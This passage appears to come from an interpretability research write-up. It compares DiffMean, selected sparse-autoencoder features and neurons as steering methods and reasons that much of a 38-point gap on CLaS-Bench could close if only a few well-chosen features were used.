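Those experiments and CLaS-Bench both tested DiffMean, which allows a rough comparison. The selected features did slightly better than DiffMean in those experiments, and the neurons did slightly worse than DiffMean in CLaS-Bench. The tests used different tasks and dictionaries, so this doesn't show that selected features would beat neurons. But it suggests that most of the 38-point gap in CLaS-Bench could disappear if the SAE method used only a few well-chosen features.
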